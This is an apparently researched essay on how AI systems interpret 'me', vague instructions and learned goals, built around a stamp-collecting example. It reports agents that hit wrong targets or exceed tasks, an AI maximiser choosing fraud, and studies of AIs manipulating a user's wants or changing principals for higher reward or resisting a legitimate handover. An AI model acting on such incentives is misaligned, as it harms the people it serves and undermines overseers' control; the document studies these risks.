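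*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) recommends separating the two influences by comparing the listener's conclusions with those of someone who takes the words only literally. All three readings are compatible with Anna's words, so a literal listener with the first set of priors would keep those priors, at 90%, 10% and 0.01%. Reasoning about why she chose those words moves the probability of reading 1 by about six percentage points, and nearly all the rest of the listener's conclusion comes from knowing what collectors are like.

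Speakers also depend on this knowledge. Anna can be brief because she expects a listener with roughly her own view of what is normal. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), which studies how people understand short alerts, explicitly assumes that the speaker plans her words around a listener who fills the gaps from suitable priors and keeps doing so as the situation changes. An AI with unusual priors could misread Anna even if both followed the paper's model exactly.

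The model also has to be given the list of readings, so someone must think of "buy stamps she doesn't already own" before the model can assign it a probability.

### The Outcome Pump

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* looks at what happens when no listener fills the gaps in a request. In its example, your elderly mother is inside a burning building, and you can't go in after her because you are in a wheelchair. You have an Outcome Pump, a device with a tiny time machine that resets time unless a particular outcome occurs.

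The pump makes outcomes more or less likely by changing how often each one triggers a reset. If heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, a fair coin comes up tails at odds of 99 to 1. The pump has no mind and can't take instructions in English, so you hold up a photograph for its scanners to identify your mother, and you set it to make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building.

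The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, leaving her far from the centre of the building, as you specified. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and it avoids any future in which you press it. Before you can reach the button, a burning beam falls and kills you. The pump allows this outcome because you never press the button.

If you add a rule against explosions, your mother might instead fall out of a second-floor window and break her neck. Yudkowsky argues that you would never finish adding such rules, because each one captures only one of the huge number of judgements you would make if you saw the possible outcomes. You want your mother alive, unburned and not terrified. You would let the family dog die to save her, but not another person. You wouldn't have to spell any of this out for a human rescuer, because it wouldn't occur to them to blow up the building.

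Yudkowsky's conclusion that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality" is much more plausible for a device that can bring about almost anything physically possible than for a weaker AI. It goes too far as a claim about requests in general, and Yudkowsky himself makes an exception for genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent. An AI that can only order from three shops with a card limited to £60 can do Anna little harm, however badly it understands her.

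In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note at the top of the essay. He objected that people were citing it as proof that he and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works, had expected superintelligent machines to find human values very hard to understand or predict. He calls this false and says the example isn't about an AI. He says the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, roughly the length of the shortest full description of them. That complexity bears on how much it takes to give a machine the right goals, not on what a machine could predict.

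The essay supports him on this. Neither the pump nor Hay's stamp collecting device receives a sentence it could misunderstand, so both stories are poor evidence about how an AI would interpret Anna's English.

### The cost of maximising an incomplete description

A small gap in the description of a goal does little damage if the AI acting on it doesn't search very hard. Suppose the description fails to rule out fraud, and an AI can think of a million plans for getting stamps. Only one plan involves fraud, and it yields the most stamps. An AI that picks a plan at random will commit fraud one time in a million, while an AI that ranks the plans by number of stamps and picks the top one will commit fraud every time.

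Considering more plans makes this worse. Among ten ordinary plans, the one that yields the most stamps is probably a good auction strategy. The more plans the AI considers, the more likely the top plan gets its stamps by sacrificing something the description doesn't mention.

An AI can make this mistake even when its probabilities are right. Suppose it has the three posteriors and must choose among three plans: buying 300 stamps with the usual money, buying 10,000 with the whole balance, or getting ten million by fraud. It counts a plan's stamps only under the readings that permit the plan, then averages over the readings. Every reading permits the first plan, which scores 300. Readings 2 and 3 permit the second, which scores about 1,560. Only reading 3 permits fraud, and its probability is about 0.03%, but with ten million stamps the plan still scores about 3,120. The AI therefore chooses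 fraud, even though it is 99.97% sure that Anna doesn't want it.

The average went wrong because it rewards stamps without penalizing actions Anna would hate. Suppose the AI deducts 5,000 if it empties her account against her wishes and 100,000 if it commits fraud against her wishes. The second plan then scores about −2,650 and the third about −96,800, so the AI buys the 300 stamps. But it needs to know more about Anna to choose those deductions, and they still leave out the people it would defraud, who lose their money whatever she meant. The AI could also act on the most likely interpretation of her request, or ask her what she meant.

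### Literal genies and ordinary listeners

Stories about genies usually rely on the idea that a listener can understand a wish's denotation (what the words strictly pick out) but miss its connotations (what else an ordinary listener would take from them). People who discuss AI online have argued for years about whether that idea makes sense.

Those who think it doesn't point out that people need context to work out even the denotation of a spoken sentence. If Anna asks where her albums are and Carl answers "Look behind you", he is telling her that they are behind her. A system that missed this would have to ignore her question, although it needs the same kind of information to work out who "you" is. On this view, interpretation has no natural stopping point, and designers would have to make a special effort to build an AI that stopped at the literal meaning. A compiler, the program that translates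 source code into machine instructions, is a real literal genie, but it can't take requests in everyday English. Some of the standard horror stories also depend on strained readings, such as counting killing everyone as curing cancer, which doesn't fit any normal sense of "cure".

Their opponents reply that grasping one kind of meaning doesn't logically imply responding to the other. A designer could write a program that uses a dictionary and a grammar to turn a sentence into a condition, then chooses the action most likely to make that condition true. Such a program could do terrible things without malice. The cancer example is also easy to repair by changing the wish to "make sure nobody has cancer", which killing everyone would literally satisfy.

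Searle's examples support the first side on how language works. A listener who knew nothing about lawns and cakes couldn't tell what "cut" requires, so even a literal interpretation takes a lot of ordinary knowledge. Today's language models are also quite unlike the dictionary-and-grammar program, because they learn from text in which people use both kinds of meaning together. Experiments are needed to find out how well they fill the gaps in practice.

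But "connotation" covers different kinds of knowledge. An AI that knows stamps shouldn't arrive in concrete may not know that Anna spends £60 a month or that she hates duplicates. Nearly everyone who speaks the language knows the first fact, but the other two are about one person, so an AI could understand her words without knowing either. The opponents are also right that an AI could interpret every part of a request correctly and then pass on only a number to maximise.

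## How well language models interpret "me" and incomplete instructions

An AI that sends Anna's stamps to the wrong address may have misunderstood the word "me", despite having the information it needed to interpret it. Or it may have understood "me" but placed the order without checking which of two customers called Anna Berg was asking, even though it could have found out. A better grasp of English prevents misunderstandings but does little to help an AI that doesn't check.

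### "I", "here" and "tomorrow" in reported speech

*Un-considering Contextual Information* (Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz, 2025) tested how GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 interpret indexicals. Its English Indexical Dataset has 1,600 multiple-choice questions, 400 each for "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow". Each question describes a situation, reports what someone said, and gives two possible answers for what the indexical refers to.

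One item ends with "Peter says that I am smart", where "I" is the narrator. Another version quotes Peter directly, so "I" is Peter. The description before the sentence makes one answer seem more likely, because readers expect an arrogant Peter to praise himself and a kind Peter to praise the narrator. A model that applies the rule for "I" should base its answer on whether there are quotation marks, not on Peter's character.

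| Word | Without quotation marks | Inside quotation marks |
|---|---|---|
| I | 99% right on average | above 94% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 89% for Claude, 78% at best for DeepSeek |
| you | the description sways all four models, though Gemini gets 92% | worse for every model |
| here | answers follow the description almost entirely | from 37% for GPT-4o to 97% for DeepSeek |
| tomorrow | mostly right | mostly wrong |

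DeepSeek V3 fell to 17% on quoted "I" when the description pointed to the narrator. The models nearly always counted "tomorrow" from the narrator's day, whether or not the word was in a quotation, which explains the "tomorrow" row. The description determined nearly every answer on unquoted "here", where the models scored over 96% with one kind of description and under 2% with the other. The paper's text attaches the high score to the misleading descriptions, which contradicts its own scoring rule, so the labels are probably swapped.

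The result for unquoted "I" is reassuring for Anna's request, but the results for quotations matter more when one AI passes her words to another. The message 'Anna Berg wrote: "Buy me stamps"' is safe only if the recipient reads the quoted "me" as Anna, and DeepSeek V3 often failed at this. If Anna wrote on Monday that she needed the stamps "by tomorrow" and Carl quoted her on Wednesday, all four models would probably have taken the deadline to be Thursday rather than Tuesday.

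The test has clear limits. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and the researchers checked a quarter of them. The sentences are statements rather than requests, and each question offers only two answers, with no option for "unsure". All four models are several generations old.

The rules differ in other languages such as Turkish, where a sentence built like "Burak thinks I graduated" can mean that Burak thinks he himself graduated, even without quotation marks. Linguists call this indexical shift, and it is possible when the inner clause has an ordinary finite verb but not when a suffix turns that verb into a noun. The "I" in a Turkish order built like "Carl wants I get the stamps" could therefore refer to Carl or to whoever wrote the order.

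In *Do LLMs Recognize me, When I is not me*, Oğuz, Ciftci and Bakman (2024) wrote 156 questions about such sentences and gave them to five models. GPT-4 was right 88% of the time where Turkish allows the shift and 55% of the time where it doesn't. The context influenced its answers but the grammar of the clause had no significant effect, so it apparently treated "I" as an ordinary ambiguous pronoun. Cohere's Aya did best overall at 76%, but always answering "the speaker" would have scored 75%. The Turkish sentences left out the pronoun and marked it only on the verb, which may have made them harder than the English ones.

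*Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (Wang, Chersoni and Huang, 2026) compared five newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 320 people on a related test. Two people face each other across a long table with three plates of fruit, one near each person and one in the middle. One says "Eat that plate of fruit", somebody does, and the question is which fruit is left. People almost never answered that all three plates were left. GPT-5.1 gave that answer between 18% and 46% of the time, depending on the wording and the language.

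Possessives helped a lot. When the speaker said "that" about something on the far side of the table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the usual human answer 34% of the time, and adding "of yours" raised this to 80%. When "this" or "that" conflicted with "mine" or "yours", both people and models tended to go by the possessive. The models' odd answers may come partly from habits with exam questions, where "all of the above" is often a safe choice. About a third of the English speakers also had trouble, answering from their own side of the table when the other person was speaking. Still, Anna would do better to ask for "the stamp missing from my album" than for "that one".

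### Which messages are the AI's own

An AI also has to know which messages in a conversation it wrote itself. Suppose its conversation with Anna contains the line "I will contact the dealer". The AI should contact the dealer if it wrote that line, but wait if Anna did.

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 25 open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. They placed the same text in a conversation as the model's own message, the user's or the operator's, then asked the model who had written it. Seven models recognised their own messages. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the others.

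Li and colleagues also found an internal mark that distinguishes a model's own messages. Thirteen models had it, including all seven that recognised their messages. In a number-guessing game, the writer of a message announces that they will set the number. The model should say "Go ahead" if it wrote the message and start guessing if the user did. When the researchers edited the mark, models switched roles as predicted, without being asked who wrote the message.

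Twelve models had neither the mark nor the ability. Among the models with published scores on graduate-level science questions, those scores were unrelated to success, so a model that scores well may still confuse its own promises with Anna's. Li and colleagues did not test the leading closed models.

### Several people and one assistant

Several people speak to the same assistant in Anna's kitchen. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual chat formats have a single role for "the user". If Anna and Lena both write to the AI, the software has to put their names into the text, and the model has to use those labels to work out who each "me" refers to.

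Recent models do well when requests are labelled with their senders. Yang and colleagues gave 26 models batches of requests from people with different levels of authority, some of them in conflict, and asked which requests to accept. Their score penalises both accepting a request that should fail and refusing one that should succeed. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored 96.9 out of 100. Accepted requests were harder to carry out when users' wishes conflicted, with GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy falling from 94.2% to 86.8%. A current model would probably get both the recipient and the permission right if it saw Lena's name beside her request and a rule that Anna decides on spending.

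Speech doesn't come with labels that identify the speaker. *Voices as Handles* (Xu, Zheng and Harwath, 2026) presents SpeakerBind, a test in which several people share a voice assistant. The users talk about the same topics on different occasions but report different facts. For example, one has taken up pottery and another cooking. When someone later asks, "What hobbies did I practice?", the assistant has to match the voice with earlier conversations and leave out everyone else's hobbies.

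The researchers used one fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and varied only the information it had about the speakers. With a bare transcript, it answered 24% of 6,000 questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 70% when a small added component converted each voice into input the model could use, and was 72% with the speakers' true names. When the researchers deliberately assigned the relevant remarks to the wrong people, accuracy fell to 3%.

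The low score on bare transcripts says little about the model's grasp of "I". Nobody could tell from the written words "buy me stamps" whether Lena or Anna had said them. The remaining errors with true names are the model's own, and they were most common when it had to collect several facts from different conversations. (A language model wrote the dialogues, so real families may be messier.)

In *AFA* (2026), a shared assistant that identifies the speaker and retrieves that person's stored history raised its personalisation score from 35.7% to 61.3%. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (2026) explains that confusing two people can have lasting effects, because one person's information enters the other's profile and can affect later answers. Suppose the assistant files Lena's order for ten thousand cheap stamps under Anna. The next time Anna asks for "as many as possible", the assistant will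 misjudge her request because its estimate of her usual spending is wrong, even though it has identified her correctly.

### Whether anyone is talking to the AI

Anna might also say "Could you get me some stamps?" to Ben while the assistant is listening. Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026) studied this in *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*, using 40 scripted conversations between two people and an AI in a virtual room. The addressee was clear in 880 of the 1,200 remarks. Qwen3.6 and Mistral Small 3.2 answered or stayed silent correctly on about 99% of these. A third model, Nemotron 3, answered 62% of the remarks that were clearly for the other person.

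The other 320 remarks could have been for either listener. Qwen3.6 did little better than chance on these when the prompt didn't include whom the speaker was facing. Adding this information raised its accuracy from 56% to 99.5% when the speaker faced the intended listener, but lowered it from 55% to 9% when the speaker faced someone else. A warning that people sometimes look away from the person they are addressing made only a small difference.

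The 9% looks worse than it is, because four human judges who saw only the text of such remarks did no better than chance. The direction the speaker faced was therefore nearly the only evidence available, and following it was reasonable even though the script made it the wrong choice. A human assistant who saw Anna look at Ben while asking for stamps would also have kept quiet. But an assistant that can spend money needs better evidence than where the speaker is looking before it places an order.

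In recordings of real meetings, it can be hard to tell whom a speaker is addressing. *BEARING* (2026) finds that always answering "the whole group" is right for 47% of remarks, and the best models reach only 55–56%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received sound and video, did better than models that only read the transcript, but worse than the people. The people weren't especially accurate either, though they were not native English speakers. Even trained annotators who could go through the whole meeting agreed only moderately about who was addressing whom.

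Al-Ratrout and colleagues also studied what the AI says when one person asks about another. Qwen3.6 was much more likely to answer about the right person when it had profiles of both people. But in 45% of its answers, it also revealed something that person had never mentioned in the conversation, up from 3% when it had only the questioner's profile. Telling the model to use only what people had said aloud roughly halved these disclosures. A stricter instruction nearly ended them, but the model then refused most questions whose answers were already public. Anna's assistant needs to know her budget to interpret her request properly, but Ben could then learn the figure by asking the assistant what she might like for her birthday.

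### Adapting to a speaker who leaves things out

Models readily fill the gaps in an instruction with the kind of inference Grice described. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) examined what they do when those inferences fail. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 built structures from coloured blocks for two simulated speakers, Pia and Lisa. Both speakers sometimes left out a colour or a number, as in "Stack three blue blocks… Then stack two blocks to the left". Most listeners assume that the next two blocks are also blue. That assumption was always right for Pia, but for only 4 of Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions. After each attempt the model saw the structure the speaker had wanted, so it could learn how far to trust that speaker.

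With Pia, the models made the expected inference between 89% and 98% of the time without any training on the task. In one version of the experiment, they rated their confidence from 1 to 4. GPT-5.1's ratings were 0.6 points lower on Lisa's incomplete instructions than on Pia's, Gemini's were 0.28 lower and Claude's were 0.1 lower. All three stayed confident when the instruction was complete, whoever gave it, so the lower ratings were due to the missing words rather than a general doubt about the speaker's competence.

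In a second version, the model could ask one question per instruction. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10 and a question cost 5. If a guess is right with probability p, guessing earns on average

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Asking earns 10 − 5 = 5 points, provided the model then builds correctly. Asking is therefore better than guessing whenever p, the chance that the guess is right, is below 3/4. A guess about Pia's meaning is nearly always right and earns about 10 points. The usual guess about Lisa's meaning is right a third of the time and loses about 3 points on average. A builder who knew both speakers would never ask Pia a question and would ask Lisa about all 12 incomplete instructions.

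| Builder | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |
| Ideal builder | 0 | 12 | – |

GPT-5.1's ratings were the most sensitive to Lisa's unreliability, but it never asked her anything, even though it understood her well enough to know it should check. Gemini asked both speakers about almost everything, which protected it from Lisa's unreliability but wasted points on Pia. The half of the human participants who asked any questions did adapt to the speaker, asking about 37% of Lisa's instructions and 28% of Pia's, even though they received no answers.

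Anna resembles Pia if her short requests have always meant "about the usual", and an assistant that asks for her budget every month is behaving like Gemini. Ben may be more like Lisa, because when he says "get me some stamps" he means a single first-class stamp one week and a collector's album the next. An assistant should interpret the same words differently depending on which of them is speaking, and none of the three models did this well. However, the block game is very simple, and asking a question in real life doesn't carry a fixed penalty.

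### Wrong targets and excessive actions

A wrong guess in the block game loses ten points. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies guesses that could delete a company's data. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, covers 69 kinds of task in releasing and running software, such as deleting an expired file or restarting a service. Each task has 32 versions of the instruction, making 2,208 in all. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the object, and whether a mistake would spread to systems that other people use. Everything else, including the correct action, stays the same.

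The researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek V4 in five combinations of model and supporting software. No human approved individual steps. A program compared the system's state before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than the task required.

Depending on the combination, agents did one or both of these in 27% to 46% of all runs, and in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they took any action. Vague targets did the most harm. Among runs with an action, agents hit a wrong target in 10% when the instruction named a unique object, and in 75% when it contained only a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several objects. Vagueness about the action mattered less, because agents could often work out what to do if they knew the target.

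The possible damage made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained setting and in 64% when it described a shared one. A careful person would be much more hesitant to act in the shared setting.

Anna might give a vague target, such as "sell the old ones". She could mean the stamps she has owned longest, the ones printed earliest or the duplicates she set aside last winter. Knowing English doesn't settle which, so an agent that sells her Victorian stamps has failed to check. An agent can also do too much. Even when the target was named, 31% of the runs in which the AI acted went further than necessary. For Anna, that would be like selling a whole album to get rid of one stamp, and asking which stamp she meant wouldn't prevent it.

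When agents held back, they asked a question or stopped after a plan or an analysis, and hardly ever refused outright. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in about 40% of all runs and DeepSeek V4 in under 2%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs with its developer's own software and in 10.5% with another program, so the tendency to ask doesn't depend only on the model.

These rates don't predict how often accidents happen in practice. Many companies require approval for risky steps, and real workers have background knowledge that the test leaves out. Most of the models tested were also small and inexpensive.

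### Two customers with the same name

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the problem of the two Anna Bergs, and it includes much newer models. In one of its tasks, a user asks the AI to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation. There are two such reservations, and the researchers varied how much of this the search tool revealed. The table gives the share of runs in which the AI went ahead.

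| What the search returns | 36 earlier models | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |
| One reservation and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One reservation and no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |

Most of the earlier models could report that there were two reservations when the researchers asked separately, but most of those still cancelled the one they could see, without opening the second record, in at least a quarter of runs. The three newest models opened the second record every time and never cancelled. More reasoning had a similar effect on an older model, gpt-oss-120b, which opened the second record in under 10% of runs at low reasoning effort and over 90% at high effort.

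A user's statements can also mislead an AI. When the request added that there was only one reservation, 18 earlier models cancelled more often, even though the count showed more than one. The rate rose from 65% to 78%. If Anna says she has only one account with a dealer but the dealer's system lists two, a model like these may rely on her statement and use the first account it finds.

In the last row of the table, nothing suggests a second reservation, so even the best model has no reason to look for one. It also can't question the user about every search that returns a single result. The mistake is therefore neither a failure to understand nor a failure to check.

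Zhao and colleagues then added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated online shop. The shop's search tool returned only the first match. When that match was the other customer, 13 earlier models changed the wrong person's account in about a quarter of conversations, mostly without raising any doubt. Two of the newest models did so in about one in five conversations.

Returning every match reduced these errors, but the AI then often told the user things about the other customer. The successful fix was a search tool that required the customer's street and returned nothing until the street matched. As long as the user knew the address and gave it truthfully, no order could reach the wrong account, and the models completed as many tasks as when only one customer had that name. If Anna's stamp dealer used such a tool, her AI would have to supply her street before ordering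 anything, so it couldn't charge the other Anna Berg by mistake.

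## What an AI ends up wanting when it copies a goal that contains "me"

To run a single errand for Anna, an AI only has to work out who "me" is. An AI that learns lasting goals from what people say and do also has to store Anna's wish in some form. A form that refers to Anna today, such as "my owner", may refer to someone else after the AI changes owners.

### Three ways to store one wish

Suppose Jamal says, "I want to marry the prettiest girl in the county." If he is in love with Rosa and thinks nobody is prettier, his wish is de re, and he would still want to marry her if someone prettier moved in next door. If he cares about status and wants whoever is the prettiest, it is de dicto, and the newcomer would change his plans. The two wishes differ in where the description comes:

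de re: there is a woman w, and Jamal wants [Jamal marries w]

de dicto: Jamal wants [Jamal marries whichever woman is the prettiest]

Neither line captures Jamal's de se wish to be the husband himself. If he came to believe he was Joe Biden, he might be upset to hear that she was marrying someone called Jamal.

If Zora reports that Jamal wants to marry the prettiest girl in the county, she may mean the girl he considers prettiest or the one she does. An AI's record of someone's wishes can be ambiguous in the same way. When Anna says she wants the finest stamp in the sale, the AI should normally bid for the one she would consider finest, even if it would rank another higher.

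An AI that learns from Anna's "I want stamps" could end up with any of three goals. While Anna is its principal, the de re and de dicto goals lead to the same purchases, so nobody could tell from them which goal it had. The purchases differ if Anna gives up collecting and passes the account, including the AI, to Ben, who has never cared for stamps.

| What the AI wants | What it tries to do after the handover |
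|---|---|
| Anna has stamps (de re) | keep sending stamps to Anna, who no longer wants them |
| Its principal has stamps (de dicto) | send stamps to Ben, who never wanted any |
| It has stamps itself (de se) | keep collecting for itself, whoever is in charge |

All three goals contain "stamps" but not Anna's reasons for wanting them. A goal such as "my principal gets what my principal wants" leaves open what the principal wants as well as who the principal is, so an AI with that goal would find out what Ben likes.

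### A reason to change principals

An AI whose goal refers to "my principal" can advance that goal by changing who its principal is. If it wants its principal to have as many stamps as possible, it could buy another 300 for Anna, but it would do far better by helping a dealer who already has 50,000 take over the account. Likewise, an AI that wants its principal to be satisfied has a reason to prefer one who is easily satisfied.

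Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse a similar problem, in which the principal stays the same but the AI can change what the principal wants. In one example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. He hates this at first, so the AI loses 100 points, but once converted he gives it 100 points each time it shows him more. If the designers score the AI by what Bob wants at each moment, converting him is worthwhile if the AI plans at least three steps ahead.

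Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a simple case, in which a person's wants change only if the AI acts and can't change back. If the AI can earn a higher average score after the change than it could without it, then an AI that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. The proof depends only on the scores, so the same reasoning applies if the "change" replaces one principal with another.

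Suppose Anna is fussy and gives her AI at most 6 points a month, while Ben would give it 9 for almost anything. Putting Ben in charge takes the AI a month, during which it earns nothing. After h months the AI has at most 6h points if it stays with Anna and 9(h − 1) if it switches to Ben, so switching earns more whenever h is more than 3.

Putting Anna's name in the goal removes this incentive but gives the AI a reason to resist a legitimate handover, or to win the account back for her afterwards. Carroll and colleagues find a similar problem when they score the AI by the wants Bob had at the start. If he was already a conspiracy theorist and later recovers on his own, the AI's best plan is to make him one again. They compare eight ways of deciding which wants should count, and each one either rewards unwelcome influence or can make the AI so cautious that it does nothing.

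One of the cautious rules forbids the AI to alter how a person's wants would have developed without it. A similar rule about principals, that the AI must serve whoever would have been in charge without its interference, looks more practical. The AI can hardly help Anna with her collection without affecting her tastes, but it can buy her stamps for years and leave control of the account unchanged, so the rule about principals would prevent little that she needs.

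### Learning a value that refers to "us"

Effective Altruism Forum contributor philgoetz argues that an AI that learns human values by inverse reinforcement learning could cause much more harm if the value it copies concerns everyone.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from what they do. A program takes several possible reward functions, which are rules that score situations or actions, and calculates how likely the person's behaviour would be under each. It typically assumes that people usually choose what scores well, for example by choosing each option with a probability proportional to exp(score).

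Suppose Anna spends £5 on one stamp missing from her album when she could have bought twenty duplicates for the same price. If she wants as many stamps as possible, say the duplicates score 2 and the missing stamp 0. If she wants a complete album, the scores are reversed. Her choice then has a probability of 0.88 if she wants a complete album and 0.12 if she wants as many stamps as possible. A program that started by treating the two goals as equally likely would put the probability that she wants a complete album at 88% after this purchase, and at 98% after another like it.

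The program now has an estimate of what Anna wants, but its designers still have to decide what an AI should do with it. The argument by philgoetz concerns an AI that adopts human values as its own, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. What humans care about most is other humans. When they talk about poverty or suffering, they mean human poverty and suffering.
2. This concern could be for humans as such (de re), for any creature with certain qualities (de dicto), or for "us" (de se).
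3. Concern for "us" is the most likely. Otherwise it would be a remarkable coincidence that people favour their own species out of all those on Earth, whereas evolution would be expected to produce concern for one's own kind.
4. A faithful copy of the value keeps the reference to "us".
5. In an AI's copy, "us" means AIs.
6. An AI that faithfully copied the value would therefore care about AIs instead of humans.

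Designers could write "humans" wherever the original has "us", but philgoetz doubts that the result would behave like the original. Values that people hold because something is "good for us" share a justification, so people would keep or drop them together. After the substitution, each value becomes a separate commitment with little to justify it. The AI might give these commitments the wrong relative weights or hold them fanatically. He leaves open whether some adjustment could fix this. If one can, he expects a learning process to find it by tuning the copy until it behaves like the original, so he thinks inverse reinforcement learning may be the only method with a chance of working.

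Copying a concern for certain qualities wouldn't be safe either. He wrote a fable in which humans claim to value such qualities, but the AIs have more of them and conclude that they should replace humans as custodians of life on Earth.

### Whether people favour humans as "us"

The apparent coincidence in the third step may have a cause. It is no accident that the particular woman a child loves is the child's own mother. Evolution and upbringing could likewise direct a de re concern at one's own species, so we can't infer a value's form from its origin.

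Caviola et al. (2022), in *Humans first*, tested whether people think everyone should favour their own species or everyone should favour humans. They asked 394 Americans about a rescuer who could bring food to either trapped humans or trapped chimpanzees of similar mental ability. 79% said a human rescuer should feed the humans, and 60% said a chimpanzee rescuer should feed the chimpanzees.

If people cared only about loyalty to one's own kind, the two figures would be about the same. If they cared only about humans as such, hardly anyone would have told the chimpanzee to feed other chimpanzees. The same pattern appeared with imaginary extraterrestrials as intelligent as humans, where 55.8% said a human should put a human first and 40.1% said an extraterrestrial should put its own kind first.

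Mental abilities matter too. In another of the studies, 3.1% of answers favoured saving a chimpanzee over a human of equal mental capacity, but 28.9% did when the chimpanzee's capacity was higher. Human concern therefore seems to mix all three forms, and a faithful copy would contain the mixture. (These studies asked what is right, which may differ from what actually moves people.)

### Whom an AI counts as "us"

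Language models can have a preference that behaves like a de se preference. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to match the names "GPT" and "Gemini" with good and bad words. Through the API, where nothing told GPT-4o which model it was, it showed no significant preference. When the researchers told it that it was ChatGPT, 94% of its answers favoured GPT, compared with 0.2% when they told it that it was Gemini.

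Lehr and colleagues got similar results when they told models that they were Kingo, an AI that doesn't exist. The preference followed whatever name the model took to be its own.

A preference for oneself is different from concern for AIs in general. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) comes a little closer to measuring that concern, although it tested how readily models go along with a majority, not whether they care what happens to the group. It found that belonging to the same group increased conformity most when the others were also AIs.

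There is also evidence that an AI's "we" can include people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, when asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". The paper suggests that a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, a lot of them human, and that the assistant is one of these characters. If so, an AI that learns "we" from human writing may sometimes use it as a human would.

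Models also rank humans far above animals. In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), they nearly always chose to save one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, and they favoured humans over equally capable chimpanzees. If their concern had shifted entirely to AIs, they would have no obvious reason to do this. In the dog and pig dilemmas, they favoured humans more strongly than human adults or children did, which fits the worry that a copy may be more rigid than the original. Some of these choices could have other reasons, such as a human's longer life expectancy.

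*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compared models' priorities when their actions affected humans and when their actions affected other AIs. Averaged over ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher when humans were affected, and truthfulness ranked 3.8 places higher when AIs were. More capable models generally had more similar priorities in the two cases. Overall, the evidence doesn't support assuming that an AI's "us" must mean AIs, but it also doesn't show that "us" reliably includes humans.

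### Wanting a cookie and wanting someone to have one

One reader replied to philgoetz that inverse reinforcement learning doesn't normally make this mistake. An AI that watches someone try to get a cookie learns the goal "this human gets a cookie", not "I get a cookie", unless its designers deliberately make it do otherwise. The reader conceded that vaguer plans, in which an AI learns human values and then wants the same things, might have the problem.

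Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) had drawn the same distinction in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A robot can learn from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee, "but we don't want the robot to want coffee!" They propose giving the robot the fixed aim of maximising the human's reward and having it learn what that reward is. They model this as a game in which the human and the robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what earns it.

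The game gives the human a reason to teach. In one version, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to her and a staple 0.49. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that saw only this would conclude that she prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 45.9 to her. If she made one of each instead, the robot could infer that she values them almost equally and make 50 of each, worth 50.

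In his answer to the cookie reply, philgoetz says the example is too simple. Whether people want a cookie depends on how hungry they are, how healthy the cookie is and what else they want. An AI that had learned only "this human gets a cookie" would pursue cookies as single-mindedly as Hay's device pursues stamps. He adds that, for many values, we want the AI to act as a person would rather than get the person to act.

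He is right about that, especially for skills. A car that learns by watching a driver should keep itself in its lane, wherever the driver is. An AI that controls a robot arm and sees Anna pick up stamps with tweezers should use tweezers itself, but it should want Anna to have the stamps. Whether a program gets this right depends on how its designers describe the situation. If the reward function scores "whoever is acting has a cookie", the robot will want cookies for itself when it acts, whereas if the function scores "this man has a cookie", the robot will want him to have one.

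### Serving a value without sharing it

Most of the argument about "us" fails if the AI serves human values without adopting them. Such an AI treats Anna's concern for "us" as a fact about Anna, so "us" means whomever she means by it, and the AI has no copied "us" that could come to mean AIs.

The form of Anna's concern still matters for interpreting her instructions. If she asks her AI to give £1,000 to whatever would help people most, it may one day have to decide whether software copies of people count. The answer could depend on whether she cares about humans as such, about certain qualities or about "us".

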